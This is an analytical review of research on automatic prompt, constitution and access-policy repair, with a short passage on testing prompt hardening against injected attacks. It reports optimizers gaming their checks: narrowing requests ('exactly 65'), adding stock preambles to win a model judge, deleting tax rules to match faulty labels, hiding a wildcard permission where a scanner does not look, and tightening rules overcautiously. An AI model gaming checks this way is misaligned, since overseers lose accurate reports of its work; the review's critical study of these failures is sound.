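Optimizers do improve prompts. Singhal and colleagues compared four of them on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. One of the four, MIPROv2, is an older optimizer that searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. For each task, they used 50 questions for rewriting the prompt and split the rest between choosing the best prompt and a final test. GPT-4o averaged 71% with a plain prompt, 85% with TextGrad's prompts, 87% with GEPA's and MIPROv2's, and 87.5% with PrefPO's. The differences among the top optimizers are mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

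A ready-made prompt with three worked examples scored 83%, so the gain over a decent conventional prompt is two to five points, not sixteen. Comparisons between optimizers also depend on who runs them. *GEPA* reports beating MIPROv2 by more than 10%, including 12 points of accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the two tied in Singhal and colleagues' tests.

Wahi offers a little evidence from production. On a suite of 100 contract-editing cases, one optimization pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case.

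A held-out score is a good test of intent on puzzles like these, because each question has one right answer and the checker has that answer. The optimizer can't do well on new questions without doing what the author wanted. But for a summary or a polite refusal, the checker can test only a few properties of the output.

### A request for "at least 50" becomes "exactly 65"

Singhal and colleagues looked for this problem in IFEval, a benchmark of 541 written requests with formal requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a banned word. They kept the 148 requests on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 tries. They then optimized each request separately with TextGrad, with PrefPO and with a variant of PrefPO that told the rewriter to change as little as possible. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and GPT-5 wrote the criticism and the rewrites. After 15 rounds, they selected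 the first version that passed all 20 of its runs or, if none did, the one with the highest pass rate.

Some of the winning prompts were stricter than the original requests. "At least 50" sentences became "exactly 65", presumably because a model that miscounts by a few sentences will still write more than 50. A limit of 300 words became 200, and other rewrites banned words that no requirement mentioned. Singhal and colleagues call this *prompt hacking*. They had GPT-4.1 check for it, using the majority of three votes on each prompt. It flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts, 37.2% of PrefPO's and 31% of the minimal-change variant's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests.

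Asking for "exactly 65" sentences may not change the author's intent, although the word "hacking" suggests that it does. A reply with 65 sentences still meets the minimum of 50. If the author would accept any reply of that length, every reply that obeys the new prompt lies in $I(x)$, so the set of new violations $V$ is empty and the rewrite is intent-preserving. People often narrow their own instructions this way, as when they plan to reach the station at 8:45 for a nine o'clock train.

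Each IFEval request is a one-off, but the danger grows when a prompt has to serve many inputs. In a standing prompt for summarising contracts, "at least 50 sentences" might produce a 120-sentence summary of a very long contract. If that line is changed to "exactly 65", the assistant has to leave out clauses that the old prompt would have covered, and the author would reject some of those summaries. $V$ then has members, even though the edit is worded the same as before.

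The author may also care about replies as a collection. TextGrad produced a 4,002-character prompt for a poem that is about two people meeting in a coffee shop and ends with a set sentence. The prompt bans contractions, possessives, quotation marks, titles and accented letters, and requires the spelling "cafe". One poem without an apostrophe is probably acceptable, but a thousand would be a strange body of work. $I(x)$ is defined for one reply at a time, so it can't capture this problem. PrefPO's prompt for the same poem was 350 characters long and also passed every run, so the bans were unnecessary. Singhal and colleagues say that such restrictions degrade quality in ways the score doesn't capture, which seems likely, but they did not measure it.

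### What the 86% is worth

Singhal and colleagues built PrefPO at the company Distyl AI, and they also chose the definition of hacking, the judge and the rival optimizer. Nobody checked the judge's flags by hand. Sixteen of their colleagues rated some prompts for readability and ease of maintenance, but not for hacking. The judge's three votes were usually unanimous, which shows only that GPT-4.1 answers the same question consistently.

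The flags are an odd measure of changed intent because the judge is given the rewritten prompt and the list of checkable requirements, but not the original request. One original request was for start-up ideas for developing regions and included the sentence "Make sure the response is in English." The judge flagged that sentence because no requirement mentioned language. The judge's instructions also limit flags to restrictions on structure or format, so a rewrite that moved the poem from a coffee shop to a railway station would not be flagged.

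The 12.8% allows a rough correction. Let $q$ be the share of prompts that the judge flags, $h$ the share that really are hacked, $s$ the share of hacked prompts that it catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate on the others. Then

$$q = sh + f(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If none of the original requests is hacked, $f$ is 12.8%. If $f$ is also the same for rewritten prompts and the judge catches every hack, the corrected rates are 84% for TextGrad, 28% for PrefPO and 21% for the minimal-change variant. If the judge catches only 90% of hacks, they rise to 95%, 32% and 24%. The 12.8% might instead be correct flags for surplus details that the rewrites kept. In that case, the useful figure is the share of the other 129 prompts that were flagged after rewriting, which for TextGrad is 108 prompts, or 84%.

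The assumption that $f$ stays the same is the most likely to fail. The judge checks each line of a prompt for extra restrictions, so a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals. If, as an extreme case, no prompt is hacked and false alarms occur at a constant rate per unit of length, a prompt $k$ times as long as the original would avoid a flag with probability $0.872^k$.

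| Prompts | Flagged, of 148 | Corrected for the baseline | Flags expected from length alone | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 19 (12.8%) | 0% (assumed) | 13% (assumed) | none (by selection) |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 46 (31%) | 21% | 26% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 55 (37.2%) | 28% | 48% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 127 (85.8%) | 84% | 87% | 84.5% |

The close match for TextGrad is partly luck, since the lengths are averages over all the prompts in each optimizer's pool, not just the winning ones. Even so, the match means that without a human check, we can't tell from the 86% whether an optimizer is gaming its requirements or just writing long-winded prompts. The printed examples show that TextGrad sometimes narrows requests, but we don't know how often.

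The last column may also overstate how reliable the prompts are. Singhal and colleagues note that a prompt with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 20 runs only about 36% of the time. But an optimizer that tries 15 such prompts will almost certainly find one that does, if the runs are independent. Even at face value, TextGrad beat PrefPO by only three requests out of 148, a small gain for so many extra rules. The minimal-change variant had nine fewer flags than ordinary PrefPO and ten fewer perfect scores, and either difference could be due to chance.

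### Incidents in production

IFEval's requirements were at least correct. The checkers in Wahi's optimization loops for contract and code review had faults, and several rewrites won because they fitted those faults.

The placeholder that replaced a grading rubric cut the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 for a statistical reason. The working grader had given out a scatter of 4s and 5s, while the reference scores lay closer to 3, so the surrounding code's default of 3 for everything was a better guess. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the promoted prompt. (A table in the same report lists the incident among those that automatic gates stopped, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.)

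A default value also led the optimizer to delete the tax rules. The program that imported human reviewers' decisions looked for a particular string in each record. If the string was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's own comment described a violation. With a fixed prompt, a wrong label like this affects only one test case. Here the optimizer changed the prompt to match the label, so the assistant no longer ran those tax checks on any later contract.

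In another loop, where all the labels were correct, a model judge compared the assistant's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the assistant's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi doesn't say how many cases lie behind the two percentages. They can't both come from the same number of cases in any of the compliance suites, because that would take at least 65 cases and each suite has at most 19. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, although the mechanism is clear enough from the prompt.

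Optimizing the judge's own prompt led to ordinary overfitting. With a prompt tuned on 15 software directories, the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. That implies it matched about 16 of the 39 directories outside the tuning set, or 41%. A model wrote the reference scores for those 39, so the labels may account for some of the gap. Four rounds of rewording the rubric did not improve exact agreement. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

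A good rewrite can also score poorly. One changed the requested output from a single record to a list. The assistant returned a list of correct answers, but the scoring program crashed on the unfamiliar format, so the answers earned no credit.

All this comes from one author's field report on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Every model belonged to one family, each figure comes from one run, and most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases. Wahi recorded the incidents while doing other work and warns against inferring frequencies from them. The incidents are good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, and of how they happen. Wahi's guarded loop, with its mechanical checks, was a response to these incidents.

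### What PromptDoctor counts as a repair

The tools described so far rewrite prompts to raise a score. PromptDoctor looks for named faults, which seems closer to what people usually mean by repair. In *An Empirically-grounded tool for Automatic Prompt Linting and Repair*, Rzig, Paul and colleagues (2025) ran it on 2,173 prompts from open-source software, mostly using GPT-4o both to rewrite the prompts and to check the results. Using a separate definition of success for each fault, they report that it "de-biased" 68.29% of the biased prompts, "hardened" 41.81% of the vulnerable ones and improved 37.1% of those that performed poorly.

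*De-biased* means that a model judge no longer finds bias. The overall rate hides large differences between types of bias. The published percentages work out to 53 of 64 cases de-biased for gender, 2 of 16 for race and 1 of 2 for sexuality. The judge's reliability also varies widely by type. On labelled test data, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.93 for gender, 0.46 for race and only 0.13 for sexuality, where a verdict of no bias is therefore very weak evidence about the prompt.

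*Hardened* concerns prompt injection, in which a user's text contains instructions that hijack the assistant. PromptDoctor inserts 42 known attacks into each slot that a prompt leaves for outside text. Each attack is designed to make the model print a telltale string, and a rewrite succeeds if none of the strings appears. A prompt that instructed the model to answer "OK" to everything would pass all 42. The tool also checks that a hardened prompt keeps the same slots, which rules out the crudest deletions, but the instructions around the slots can still change completely.

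*Improved* means a higher score on inputs that a model has invented for the test. For open-ended prompts, the model also writes the scoring question. If a prompt asks for Markdown formatting, the question might be whether the reply is in proper Markdown, and the rest of the prompt then goes unscored. In one example from Rzig and colleagues, the original prompt is "Answer like the rapper drake", followed by the user's text. The optimized version presents the user's text as the beginning of a rap verse and tells the model to finish it in four lines, repeating the phrase "running through". If a user asks what time the shop closes, the original prompt produces an answer in the style of Drake, while the optimized one produces the rest of a rap verse. On any ordinary reading of the original prompt, this changes its intent, but the paper presents it as an example of optimization.

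Rzig and colleagues did not measure intent. They say one hardened prompt keeps the original's "intent and meaning", which looks about right, but they report no such check for the hundreds of others. The 37.1% also depends on the models used. The share of improved prompts was 71% when one Llama model did the rewriting and a smaller one did the scoring.

PromptDoctor does better where real reference answers exist. Rzig and colleagues took one optimized prompt for each of three tasks and scored it on established datasets that the optimizer had not used. Grammar correction rose from 78.2 to 88.7, summarising from 70.1 to 77.8, and English-to-Spanish translation from 24.9 to 34.9. The 10-point gain in translation was well under half the 25.6 points gained on the invented data. For bias, the tool also offers the developer several rewrites to choose from, so someone who knows the prompt's purpose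 can object.

### Repairing one clause at a time

A developer who knew which sentence caused a failure would have less reason to accept a wholesale rewrite. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, look for that sentence directly. They write two possible replies to a risky request, one that follows the policy ($y^\star$) and one that violates it ($y$), and measure how strongly a prompt $x$ tilts the model towards the good one:

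$$M(x) = \log p(y^\star \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

with each term averaged over the length of the reply. They then delete each sentence $s$ of the prompt in turn and compute the change, $M(x \setminus \{s\}) - M(x)$. If the margin rises by more than 0.2, the sentence counts as risky and the repair removes it. They test candidate additions one at a time on a bare version of the prompt, and add those that raise its margin by more than 0.15. The edited prompt replaces the old one only if its own margin is at least 0.1 higher.

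In the main example, a user asks an assistant to confirm the last four digits of a client's social security number. The procedure identifies a sentence about urgency as the most dangerous part of the prompt. Removing that sentence, adding a policy statement and reinforcing the existing safeguards raised the margin by 14.41.

Each edit comes with a measured reason, which a reviewer doesn't get from TextGrad's 4,002 characters. But $M$ compares a refusal with a disclosure, so nearly any edit that makes the assistant more inclined to refuse will raise it, even if the assistant then refuses requests the author wanted answered. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores usefulness and may delete sentences that the task needs, such as cues about urgency. In a prompt for a hospital's switchboard, the author may care most about those cues.

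The tests are preliminary. They covered five kinds of safety problem, with five further requests for each, and used a model with only about a billion parameters. Tang and colleagues also reran the whole repair procedure for each held-out request, so their results show that the method can find a repair for a new request, but not whether a prompt repaired once will work on the next one.

Confining edits to the faulty part does seem to help on a larger scale. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a system at the chatbot company Yellow.ai that generates tests from a client's requirements, simulates whole conversations and repairs the prompt until every test passes. Letting the model rewrite the entire prompt often fixed the failing tests but broke others, so the system kept cycling through repairs. Telling it to change only the sections responsible produced steady improvement in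 most cases, though the paper gives no figures for the comparison. Its headline result, 99% "production reliability" across 35 customer-service agents, means that 728 of 735 daily reruns of the test suites found no failure. The same tests had guided the repairs, and the figure includes no data on customers' experience.

### Giving each requirement its own limit

An optimizer with one combined score can pay for a gain in one place with a loss in another. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, take that option away, at least for requirements that somebody has listed. The user sets a limit $\tau_i$ for each cost $K_i$, such as the number of unnecessary tool calls, and the optimizer looks for the prompt $p$ with the highest task performance $Q(p)$ that stays within every limit. It ranks candidates by

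$$Q(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(K_i(p) - \tau_i\bigr).$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ change during the search. Each limit's weight rises when the leading prompts exceed that limit and falls when they are below it. The rewriter also receives the weights and examples of the failures, which indicate the requirement that needs attention.

Dong and colleagues tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, each with two OpenAI models, for six settings in total. CAPO met all the limits in all six. GEPA and an older optimizer, APO, each did so in one, and MOPO, which ranks prompts by Pareto comparison, did so in none. Task success with CAPO was higher than with the original prompt in five settings. In the sixth, the airline with GPT-5.1, it fell from 55% to 45%, although Dong and colleagues write that it held level. The scores move in steps of 2.5 or 5 points, which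 suggests only 40 or 20 tasks per setting. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the cost measurements, the airline and telephone prompts broke at least one limit, so a noisy model judge could be a problem.

These tests limit how often the agent can hand a customer to a human, but they set no minimum. This repeats the refund shop's mistake, because an agent that never hands anyone off meets the limit. For the airline with GPT-5-mini, CAPO cut hand-offs from 35 to 5 per 100 tasks. Task success rose from 25% to 45%, so the cut probably did no great harm there. But only the task-success score would reveal a missed hand-off, and only if the test tasks included a case that needed one.

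A separate chatbot test limited both unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests, so the optimizer could not meet one limit by ignoring the other. But it could still make a prompt less safe than the original, as long as unsafe replies stayed within the 5% limit. The original prompt led to unsafe replies in 0.8% of cases. One variant of CAPO reduced that to zero, while another let it rise to 3.1% and still met every limit. On a test set of what looks like 128 requests, that rise is from one unsafe reply to four. Dong and colleagues caution that prompt optimization does not replace hard safeguards where an action is irreversible or the stakes are high.

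## Written rules and constitutions revised by models

In AI research, a constitution is a list of written rules for how a model should behave. Developers sometimes put the list in the prompt. They can also train on it using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model picks which of two replies better follows a given rule, and its choices become training data. Either way, a model has to interpret the rules, and if two readings of a rule lead to opposite verdicts, the training data will be inconsistent.

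Models can disagree about whether a reply follows the same written rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three leading models judge whether replies complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its own models. The test requests set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from interpreting the same principle differently, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign of where the Model Spec needs clearer wording.

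In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) have a model reword rules until the disagreement goes away. Other loops rewrite rules because agents score badly under them, or because a simulated car's behaviour contradicts them.

### Turning disagreement into a number

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into requirements for a single reply, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." Their scenarios are real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. To simulate a range of readers with one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they gave it 12 reading strategies borrowed from American law. One strategy is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, another is to consider what the rule's designer wanted to achieve, and a third is to treat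 anything the text does not cover as outside the rule.

Each of these 12 interpreters answers yes or no to whether a reply complies. If $P(y)$ is the share that gives answer $y$, the disagreement over rule $c$ in scenario $s$ is the entropy

$$D_c(s) = -\sum_{y \in \{\text{yes},\,\text{no}\}} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y).$$

It is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split six to six. A single dissenter gives 0.41, and four give 0.92.

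He and colleagues picked the five rules with the highest average entropy. For each, they collected scenarios with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means at least four dissenters. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then rewrote the rules in one of two ways.

The *prompted* refiner takes a rule and three of the contentious scenarios and writes ten revisions. The program keeps the revision with the lowest average entropy and repeats the process on it, stopping after ten rounds or when the improvement drops below 0.01, whichever comes first.

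The *trained* refiner learns by reinforcement: it writes revisions, receives a reward for each, and adjusts towards the kind that earn more. The reward for turning rule $c$ into $c'$ is

$$r(c') = 0.8 \times \text{average of } \bigl(1 - D_{c'}(s)\bigr) + 0.2 \times \bigl(1 - d(c,c')\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the edit distance between the two texts, counted in characters and scaled to run from 0 to 1. Some refiners trained on a single rule and one trained on all five in turn. The last of these wrote the revisions that He and colleagues present as their best. The table shortens the wording and gives the average entropy over 5,000 held-out scenarios.

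| Rule | Original: the response must ... | Revision: the response must ... | Entropy, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| 4 | respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| 5 | respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
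| 42 | minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| 53 | minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

The reductions range from 72% to 95%. Since even one dissenter on a scenario gives 0.41, an average of 0.016 means the interpreters were unanimous on at least 96% of scenarios. The refiner had seen none of these scenarios, so overfitting to a small sample does not explain the gain in agreement.

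It may still be particular to the one model that played all 12 interpreters. He and colleagues separately gave the original rules to five different models without a reading strategy. These models disagreed about a rule on universal equality in more than 85% of scenarios. Yet when Qwen2.5-32B applied the 12 strategies to the same rule, the entropy was at most 0.03, among the lowest of all 56 rules. Qwen's readings of rules 2 and 5, two of the five chosen for repair, varied a great deal across the 12 strategies, but the five models disagreed about them in only 24% and 21% of scenarios, close to the lowest rates for any rule.

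### Agreement on an empty rule

Entropy is the same whether the interpreters all answer yes or all answer no, and it doesn't depend on which answer is right. The rule "Your response must contain words" would score a perfect 0, and so would a rule that no reply could satisfy. Held-out scenarios don't fix this, just as extra tickets would not have fixed the refund prompt, because the fault is in what the checker measures.

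A literal reader would say that a reply giving a recipe for lentil soup breaks a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture, because the recipe never mentions torture. A reader who looks to the rule's purpose would probably say the reply complies, because the recipe does no harm. Both would agree that it complies with "not promote or condone". The revision is arguably a good repair of a badly worded rule, but it also removes the duty to oppose torture. Suppose a prison guard mentions beating an inmate and wants help only with the layout of the incident report. A reply that fixes the layout without addressing the beating breaks the old rule but satisfies the new one. Whether this reply belongs to the set of new violations, $V$, depends on whether the rule's author wanted models to object without being asked.

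Rules 4 and 5 changed in the same way, from a positive duty to a prohibition. (He and colleagues' discussion of Rule 2 describes the change backwards, as if the revision had added a duty to denounce. Their list of original and revised rules shows the opposite.)

He and colleagues may have introduced some of the ambiguity when they rewrote Anthropic's principles, which were meant for choosing between two replies, as requirements on a single reply. A judge applying a principle about torture to two soup recipes can call it a tie. Given only one recipe, the judge has to decide whether it complies with a requirement that has nothing to do with it.

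The interpreters may have come to agree that most replies fail Rules 42 and 53. A soup recipe does not "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", and nor do most ordinary replies. Training on those verdicts would penalise harmless recipes or teach the model to add remarks about catastrophe to them. The entropies in the table would look the same if the interpreters had agreed that most replies pass, so they can't show which happened.

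Some vagueness may also be intentional. Legislators often choose a broad standard over a precise rule because they can't foresee every case, and He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can be a legitimate choice. But a refiner that minimises entropy treats all ambiguity as a defect.

To guard against lost meaning, He and colleagues told the prompted refiner to keep the rule's "core intent", included the edit-distance term in the trained refiner's reward, and had people review the results. The edit-distance term can favour the smaller of two equally effective edits, but it can't stop a complete rewrite that gets the interpreters to agree. When the refiner trained on a single rule, every scenario started with an entropy of at least 0.9, so a revision that brought full agreement raised the reward by at least 0.72. Replacing the entire text reduced it by at most 0.2.

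### What seven annotators thought of the revisions

Seven annotators compared each original rule with its revisions. They scored a revision 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it significantly changed it, and 0 if they were unsure. The table gives the average scores. The middle column shows each rule's score for the refiner trained on that rule alone.

| Rule | Trained on all five rules | Trained on this rule only | Prompted |
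|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (torture) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 (privacy) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 (freedoms) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 42 (threats to humanity) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 53 (long-term risks) | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.86 |
| Average above zero | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The prompted refiner did worst, although it was the only one with a written instruction to preserve intent. Its version of the rule on long-term risks requires every response to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". An average of −0.86 means that six annotators saw a significant change and one was unsure. He and colleagues explain that this method sometimes tailored a rule to the examples it saw, although its instructions also said to keep the rule generally applicable. Presumably one of the three contentious scenarios involved a song. The selection step favors rules on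 which the interpreters agree. They will nearly always agree that a reply has broken the song requirement, because almost no reply contains a safety-promoting song.

The evidence does not support crediting the edit-distance term with the trained refiners' better results. The refiner trained only on Rule 53 also had that term in its reward, yet it produced "prioritize long-term consequences for humanity", which drops the idea of risk. The prompted refiner also differed from the trained ones in other ways, because it was given example scenarios and its weights were not updated.

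The check was limited because the annotators compared sentences without seeing how the verdicts on actual replies had changed, so they could not tell if ordinary replies now failed Rule 42. They also had not written the rules. One or two of the seven thought that "not promote or condone" had significantly changed Rule 2, and the rules' author might well have agreed with them. He and his colleagues state that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee the rulemaker's intent, and they recommend human review at the end.

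*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how leaders of text-labeling projects revise their guidelines when annotators disagree, but also test new annotators on a small set of documents with settled labels. It would be worth testing revised rules the same way, on a few dozen scenarios with verdicts from the rule's author. The refiner could then gain nothing from agreement on the wrong answer, and the song rule would have failed on the first recipe.

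The panel experiment also tried to reduce disagreement by leaving the rule unchanged and telling all five models how to read it. This usually helped. On the equality rule, the panel's entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the models treated any list in the rule as complete. Although the text doesn't change, a reading strategy can reverse the verdict on a reply just as an edit can, so someone still has to check that the chosen reading is the one the author intended.

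### Constitutions evolved for a score

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, judge rules by what agents achieve under them. Six agents, all running the same model, share a small grid for 40 turns. They form two teams, each gathering materials for a building project, and they can also message, attack or rob one another. Every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. A constitution's score is

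$$0.5 \times \text{productivity} + 0.3 \times \text{survival} - 0.2 \times \text{conflict},$$

with a floor of zero. Productivity is the completed share of the two projects, survival the share of agents left at the end, and conflict the scaled number of attacks and thefts. The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so the highest possible score is 0.6.

Three rules based on the familiar trio of "helpful, harmless, honest" averaged 0.249 over ten runs. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.332. An evolutionary search reached 0.556. In each of its 30 rounds, a model received a constitution with its score and wrote a version meant to improve on it, and the search favoured the versions that scored well. (Kumar and colleagues say Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print explains the game without giving the formula. Claude also got no feedback, so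 the comparison flatters the search.)

Survival and conflict were the same under the evolved rules as under the helpful, harmless, honest ones. The entire gain came from productivity, which rose from 30% to 91%. The top evolved rule, "Deposit First", has agents hand in materials as soon as they hold them. Another allows broadcasts only when an agent finds a rich cluster of resources. Agents spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and gifts under the helpful, harmless, honest rules, often announcing a plan to fetch wood instead of fetching it. That share was 0.9% under the evolved rules.

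The search replaced the helpful, harmless, honest rules rather than repairing them, since it used them only as a benchmark and never edited them. It started from a deliberately hostile constitution whose first rule was to attack or steal from the other team whenever possible, and the printed instructions to the rewriting model contain nothing about preserving meaning. If the author's intent is a good score, a change in meaning doesn't matter, because the text is only a means to that score.

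A developer who swapped the old rules for the evolved ones because they scored 0.556 against 0.249 would lose the absolute ban on harming other agents and the honesty rule. Kumar and colleagues summarise the new position on harm as "Retaliate if attacked", but the evolved rule permits retaliation without ordering it: it forbids attack and theft "unless directly attacked in the same turn". No agent attacked another under the evolved rules, so the exception was never needed and the score could not reveal any harm from it. The score also doesn't measure whether messages are true, so ten excellent runs would not show an author who cared about honesty and harmlessness in their own right what the swap had removed.

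*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), a follow-up study, tests what happens when conditions change. In its game, six players each receive ten tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. Starting from a blank constitution, the search found a rule to contribute all ten tokens every round and another to pay a token to punish anyone who gave less. Niranjani and colleagues then kept these rules fixed and changed the multiplier.

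| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted on | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (used in the search) | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, 60 tokens go into the pool and 45 come out, so the evolved rules require players to lose a quarter of their income and punish anyone who refuses. The rules fitted the only multiplier used in the search, and they came last at 0.75. "Contribute when the pool pays back more than you put in" would have scored just as well during the search, but no test case would have scored it higher. The agents that voted on their own rules had an advantage here, because they could see the current multiplier and amend the rules every ten turns.

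Similar caution applies to *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a system that learns rules for spotting private information in documents. One model edits a rule under instructions to preserve the intent of the rule set, and the program accepts the edit if accuracy rises on a batch of eight documents. Nobody checked whether the edits preserved meaning. MAC also starts with an empty constitution and learns its rules from labelled examples, so there is no human-written wording for the edits to depart from.

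### Driving rules that grew too tight

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) is closer to repair because it starts with an existing rule that is wrong in places. The rule states conditions under which a self-driving system should pass the safety requirement of staying in its lane. An older program had inferred the rule from data, and the rule was wrong on 27 of 198 simulated drives.

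For each wrong verdict, the method looks for the smallest change to the driving conditions that flips the outcome. In the paper's example, a rule predicts that a drive will pass if the distance to the car in front is below 5.0, but a drive at 4.2 fails and one at 4.0 passes. A language model receives both drives and proposes a small edit in a fixed logical grammar, in this case lowering the limit to 4.1. The program then checks that the new rule reduces the mismatches, doesn't contradict other rules and doesn't break any that already worked.

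Eight model variants each repaired the rule, and all eight cut the checker's mismatch count from 27 to 0. Experts who read the rules found large differences in quality. Their ratings for semantic validity, the share of a rule's conditions supported by the system's stated operating limits and existing rules, ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. Their ratings for how conservatively the model had edited ranged from 0.0 to 0.9.

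The models usually erred by being too cautious. They tended to tighten limits and add conditions that the evidence did not support, such as changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". The illustration above does this slightly, since its new limit excludes both 4.2 and 4.8, but one failed drive at 4.2 is not evidence about 4.8. Tighter limits look safer, and they are also an easy way to pass. By the paper's definitions, a rule gives a verdict only when its conditions hold, so a rule whose conditions were too narrow ever to hold would contradict none of the 198 drives, even though it would be useless.

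The models' explanations were a poor guide to the quality of their rules, and a reviewer who relied on them would have picked the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated highest for explaining its changes but lowest for both validity and restraint. GPT-5 in its thinking mode had the best combination of validity and restraint but one of the weakest explanations.

These results come from one driving system and one rule, and the same 198 drives were used for both repair and evaluation, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the refined rule would perform on new drives. Gaaloul and colleagues propose searching for new simulated drives that break a refined rule, and penalising large edits even when no mismatches remain. They also describe a refined rule as a hypothesis about safe conditions, so it doesn't authorise anyone to widen the car's operating limits.

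## Access and security policies repaired to satisfy a scanner

Because software enforces an access policy to the letter, a bad rewrite takes effect on the very next request.

Most of the evidence about repairing access and security policies comes from cloud computing. Companies that rent servers and storage describe their set-up in text files, which determine who may read which data, whether disks are encrypted and which machines the internet can reach. A scanner tests these files against a list of checks. Checkov, the scanner in three of the studies below, checks, for example, whether a code repository has an approval rule attached. When a check fails, a language model can rewrite the file and run the scanner again.

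These policies mostly govern people and ordinary programs. They are still the closest case that researchers have measured in any depth to the policies that bind AI agents, which also consist of a text, a machine that enforces it and an automatic check on each rewrite. (An agent that holds a company's cloud credentials is bound by the cloud policies too.)

Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025), in *CloudFix*, set out how policies work on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources. If $S^+$ is the set of "allow" statements and $S^-$ the set of "deny" statements, then a request $q$ gets through only if

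$$\exists\, s \in S^+ : s \text{ matches } q \quad\text{and}\quad \nexists\, s \in S^- : s \text{ matches } q.$$

Everything else is denied by default. One careless "allow" is therefore enough to grant access, however strict the other "allow" statements are.

### A permission that survives its repair

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) describes a policy that allowed every storage action on every resource, written as an asterisk. A scanner check looks for that asterisk because an intruder who steals one set of credentials with such a grant can access everything. A model repaired the policy by splitting the statement in two. One new statement named a specific resource, and the other kept the asterisk where the check did not look.

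The warning disappeared, but by the rule above the second statement still matches every storage request, so the policy permits what it permitted before. The rewrite is plausible but incorrect. It may not add any new violations, but the owner is no longer warned about the existing problem.

Alsaid and colleagues call this a *deceptive fix*, but the term doesn't imply a motive, and they found no evidence that a model had noticed the gap in the check and aimed for it. Moving an asterisk is a fairly literal response to the prompt, which contained the file, the name and location of the failed check, and a request to "Produce a minimal patch that addresses only this finding", but did not explain what the check was meant to prevent.

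### What happened to 288 repairs

Alsaid and colleagues collected repairs to 96 files from each of three models. The files were written in Terraform, a language for describing cloud set-ups. Of these, 28 had a single planted fault and 68 came from real projects on GitHub. Before changing anything, Terraform can produce a plan, which lists what it would create, alter or delete. The study used fake credentials to produce the plans and never deployed a repair.

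| Layer of checking | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targeted warning is gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| The whole file scans clean | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| The file is structurally valid | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
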